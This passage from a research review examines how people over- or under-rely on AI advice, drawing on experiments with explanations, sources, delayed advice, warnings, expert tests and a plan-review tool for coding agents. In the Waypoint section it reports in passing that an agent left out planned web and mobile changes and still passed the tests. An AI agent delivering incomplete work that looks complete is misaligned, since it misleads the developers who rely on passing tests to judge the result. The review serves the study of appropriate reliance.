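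Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. In each set of reviews, the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 it was unsure about, so disagreeing with it more often risked rejecting correct answers too.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of checking. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path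 went through a wall.

The drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. A list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because it was hard to follow through the maze. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In a trial with 15 people where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit.

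In an exploratory analysis, the drawn path also raised overall accuracy on the largest mazes. Four in five of the AI's answers were right, so accuracy could not have risen if people had become as reluctant to accept right answers as wrong ones.

The two groups of researchers may have got different results because some explanations were easier to check than others. Following a written argument about an exam question takes about as much thought as answering the question, whereas a path drawn on a large maze is much easier to follow than the maze is to solve. The experiments also differed in how visible the AI's errors were. Every wrong path crossed a wall, but the words highlighted in a review could look just as sensible when the AI was wrong. An explanation has to expose errors as well as be quick to check, and a language model's explanation may not expose them, because the model can write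 a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared how explanations and links to sources affect reliance. They gave each of 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches. The table shows how often they agreed with the model.

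| Response shown | Agreed when AI right | Agreed when AI wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap starts negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, as a remedy should. Explanations raised both, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

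A builder might still want to show explanations along with sources, because at the rates in the table, people get more final answers right with both than with sources alone if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% right with both and 69% with sources alone. Someone who accepted every answer from that model would get 90% right, so with an accurate model, under-reliance would be the larger problem.

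When the model was wrong, sources also raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although about two-thirds of those answers were still wrong. Sources made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Much of the benefit depended on people opening the sources. Participants did so in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the model was wrong, people reached the right answer in 37% of the cases where they opened a source and 24% of those where they didn't. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which an application can't guarantee. Chanda and colleagues found that dermatology physicians were more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they thought its sources supported it.

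Contradictions within an answer also make people less likely to accept it. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory wrong answers they saw, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting would also make people less likely to accept right answers.

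A more recent experiment made the evidence easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use each verdict or choose to "do more research", and they could open either of the two documents behind the verdict with one click. This time, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

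Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Adding a written explanation made no significant difference to this, but it did reduce how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

The finding that explanations increase over-reliance held for language models in 2025, but not in the 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, where the evidence was one click away. That fits the idea that people check when checking takes little effort. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the documents caused. The model's stated confidence probably helped as well, and participants could choose to "do more research" without penalty.

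Other features that improve a conversation can make people check less. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to miss a broken requirement when it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

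People had some reason to accept more responses when the assistant asked questions, because the questions let it fit its responses to their preferences. But they accepted more wrong responses as well as more right ones, and their stated trust did not change, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the problem. Participants in a pilot study also rarely compared an answer with its sources. Only one of 21 noticed a factual error that contradicted the supporting material, while six noticed an unmet requirement.

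### Answering before seeing the advice

A designer can also make people think before they see the model's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this. It analysed 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people had to choose before they saw its suggestion and could then change their minds, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click to see it. They were compared with people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

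When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away chose its ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three delayed versions together. With a delay, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so the delay removed only part of the harm. The three delayed versions did not differ significantly, so answering first had no proven advantage over waiting.

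Across all the questions, the delay made almost no difference, as people got 56% right without it and 57% with it. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. The delay widened the gap because it helped more per wrong suggestion than it hurt per right one, but right suggestions were three times as common, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have lost about five right answers in every 100 because of the delay and gained one.

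People also didn't like it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants in this experiment performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Answering a question before consulting a chatbot may protect people less when the chatbot argues back. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered before the conversation, but most unsure students who got no feedback still switched to the answer of an adviser that had always been wrong. The experiments can't show whether more would have switched if they hadn't answered first. Answering first also requires a user who can attempt the task, which rules out a traveller who can't read Thai, for example.

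### General and specific warnings

General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes are easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In an experiment they cite by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students using ChatGPT to reach diagnoses took its advice about as often whether or not they saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's health experiment did no better, although their verification button reduced belief in false answers.

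A general warning can do little for calibration, even if people take it seriously, because it appears beside every answer and gives them no reason to doubt one more than another. Hedges placed at random have the same weakness. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, advice about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of particular false claims.

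Specific warnings look more promising. In research by Cabrera and colleagues, reading descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately across three kinds of task. For the menu app, such a description might read "Often misses nuts in Thai dishes". The traveller could then ask the waiter in Bangkok and keep using the app in Rome. But the builder can write that warning only if he knows how well the app handles Thai menus.

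### Expert test cases and results for each group

Developers can do more than users to find out where a model fails, but researchers have tested fewer remedies for unwarranted trust on developers. The case for expert-written tests, separate results for each group and better documentation rests mainly on argument rather than experiments. Interpretability tools can help developers decide what to test, but they can't replace testing, and data scientists often misread them.

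The programmer with the drug tool could pay a pharmacist to write 100 test cases about lesser-known drug combinations. Before seeing the tool's summary for each case, the pharmacist would write down what a correct summary must contain, such as a warning never to take the two drugs together. This would make her less likely to approve a summary just because it sounds sensible. She should also include safe combinations, because otherwise a tool that warned against every combination would get full marks.

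If an update made the tool worse at lesser-known combinations, the programmer could not detect the change with his own questions. The tool's score on the pharmacist's test, however, would fall from about 75 to about 50, which would rarely happen by chance. If the programmer acts on that score, his trust passes the causal test for this part of the tool's work, because a worse model would lower his trust.

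An expert's test has limits as well. Even if the tool passed all 100 cases, its true error rate on such questions could be almost 3%. If the programmer keeps adjusting the tool until it passes, the score becomes a poorer guide to how the tool will do on other combinations, so he needs some new cases before each release.

Reporting results separately for each group is useful in a similar way. The model with an overall accuracy of 92.4% made 36 errors in the 900 cases from group A and 40 in the 100 cases from group B. A reviewer who knows this, and not just the overall accuracy, has a reason to start with group B, where she can cover more than half of the errors by checking a tenth of the cases.

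The experiments by Cabrera and colleagues are the closest test of this remedy, because reporting a model's accuracy for a group is one way to describe where it fails. The results support giving these figures to people who use the model's outputs. They don't show whether builders who see the figures become less willing to release a model, and group figures don't help if the labels are skewed.

### Documentation of what a system can do

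A builder could also record how thoroughly a system has been tested for a particular job. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for this, developed mainly at Sandia and Los Alamos, two American national laboratories. It rates a system from 1 to 4 in five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the data or circumstances change. The table gives shortened criteria for the first two areas.

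| Level | Performance | Bias and robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows it | Nobody has considered them |
| 2 | Known for at least one similar task | Developers know the main possible biases and have measured at least one |
| 3 | Developers have systematically tested the intended task and estimated some of the uncertainty | Developers have measured several and told users when not to use the system |
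| 4 | Known in every relevant respect, including how well people do with the system's help | Developers have measured all known relevant biases and estimated the errors they cause |

The rating applies to one task at a time. If the builder of the menu app has tested only Spanish and Italian, its performance rating for Thai is at best level 2. A systematic test by a Thai speaker, with an estimate of uncertainty, could raise it to level 3. For level 4, the builder would also have to find out whether travellers with allergies avoid nuts when they use the app. This requirement is valuable because, as Bean and colleagues found, people can do much worse with a model's help than the model does alone.

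The levels describe how well people know a system's performance, not how good that performance is. An app that gets four in ten Thai ingredients wrong could reach level 4 if its builder had measured its performance thoroughly. Steinmetz and colleagues intend users to see the rating together with the performance figures. If a company advertised only "level 4", customers might take it for a mark of quality and trust the app more than they should.

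Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrate the form on two combinations of system and task. This shows that people can fill it in, but its effect on trust remains untested. To test it, researchers would have to give some users the completed form and see whether they accepted fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones.

### Reviewing an agent's plan

Many coding agents can write a plan before they change any code, which lets the developer correct a misunderstanding early. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) first asked 10 software practitioners how they review such plans. Six described skimming them, limiting their reading time or letting them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One participant had learned from repeated requests for confirmation to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

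The researchers then built Waypoint, a tool that makes a plan easier to question. The agent has to list its assumptions and mark which ones it has found evidence for. It also lists its main decisions, the alternatives it rejected and a way to check each stage. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a check, and the agent starts work only after she accepts the plan.

Sixteen people with software experience each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they didn't know, one with Waypoint and the other with the plan mode built into Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents later carried out all 32 plans without human help.

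| | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Trust in the planning tool (out of 5) | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

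Developers questioned the plans more closely with Waypoint and trusted the tool more. Fifteen of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but the developers did not do significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

When developers used Waypoint, the agents later carried out more of what they had asked for, which gives some support for the higher trust. This later work can't have caused that trust, because participants never saw the finished code. The advantage may come from both the developers' review and Waypoint's instructions to the agent to record evidence for each check. Tests of the required features didn't distinguish between the two tools, because all 32 programs passed, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. One program passed even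 though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

Felder and colleagues did not measure how often developers approved sound plans and flawed ones, so it isn't clear whether Waypoint widened the gap between those two rates or just made developers readier to approve any plan. The second possibility is a concern because they cite research by He and colleagues in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. Researchers could test this by planting a false assumption in half of the plans and counting how many of each kind developers approve with and without the tool.

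Even if Waypoint improves calibration, it won't suit every job. Review took more than twice as long, and the agent's average working time rose from 15.0 to 21.7 minutes. Some participants said they would use it for large features but not small ones, which is sensible if mistakes in small changes are easy to fix.

### Teaching people about AI

Haritz and colleagues argue that schools should make calibrated trust a goal of teaching about AI. In their approach, pupils might sort pictures of animals by hand, draw their sorting rules as a tree and then program them, to learn how a classifier works and why it makes mistakes. They base their case on earlier research, not on a trial of these lessons. Some of that research found that knowing more about AI tends to lower people's trust in systems whose workings they can't see, which is an improvement only if they mainly lose trust in wrong answers.

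Other evidence gives little reason to expect general instruction to bring trust into line with reliability. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident, those people rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. Planted errors also lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan, even though the doctors had been trained in AI. That trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped.

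Learning to use a chatbot more skilfully may raise confidence more than accuracy. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, showed them useful follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or for reasons why an answer might be wrong, and had them try the same questions again. People changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. This is only weak evidence, because the study was small and people answered the same questions twice.

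The better results for descriptions of particular failures suggest that people need to know about the specific system they are using. The traveller could learn from a lesson on how language models work that her menu app might be wrong, but not that it is much worse at Thai than at Italian.
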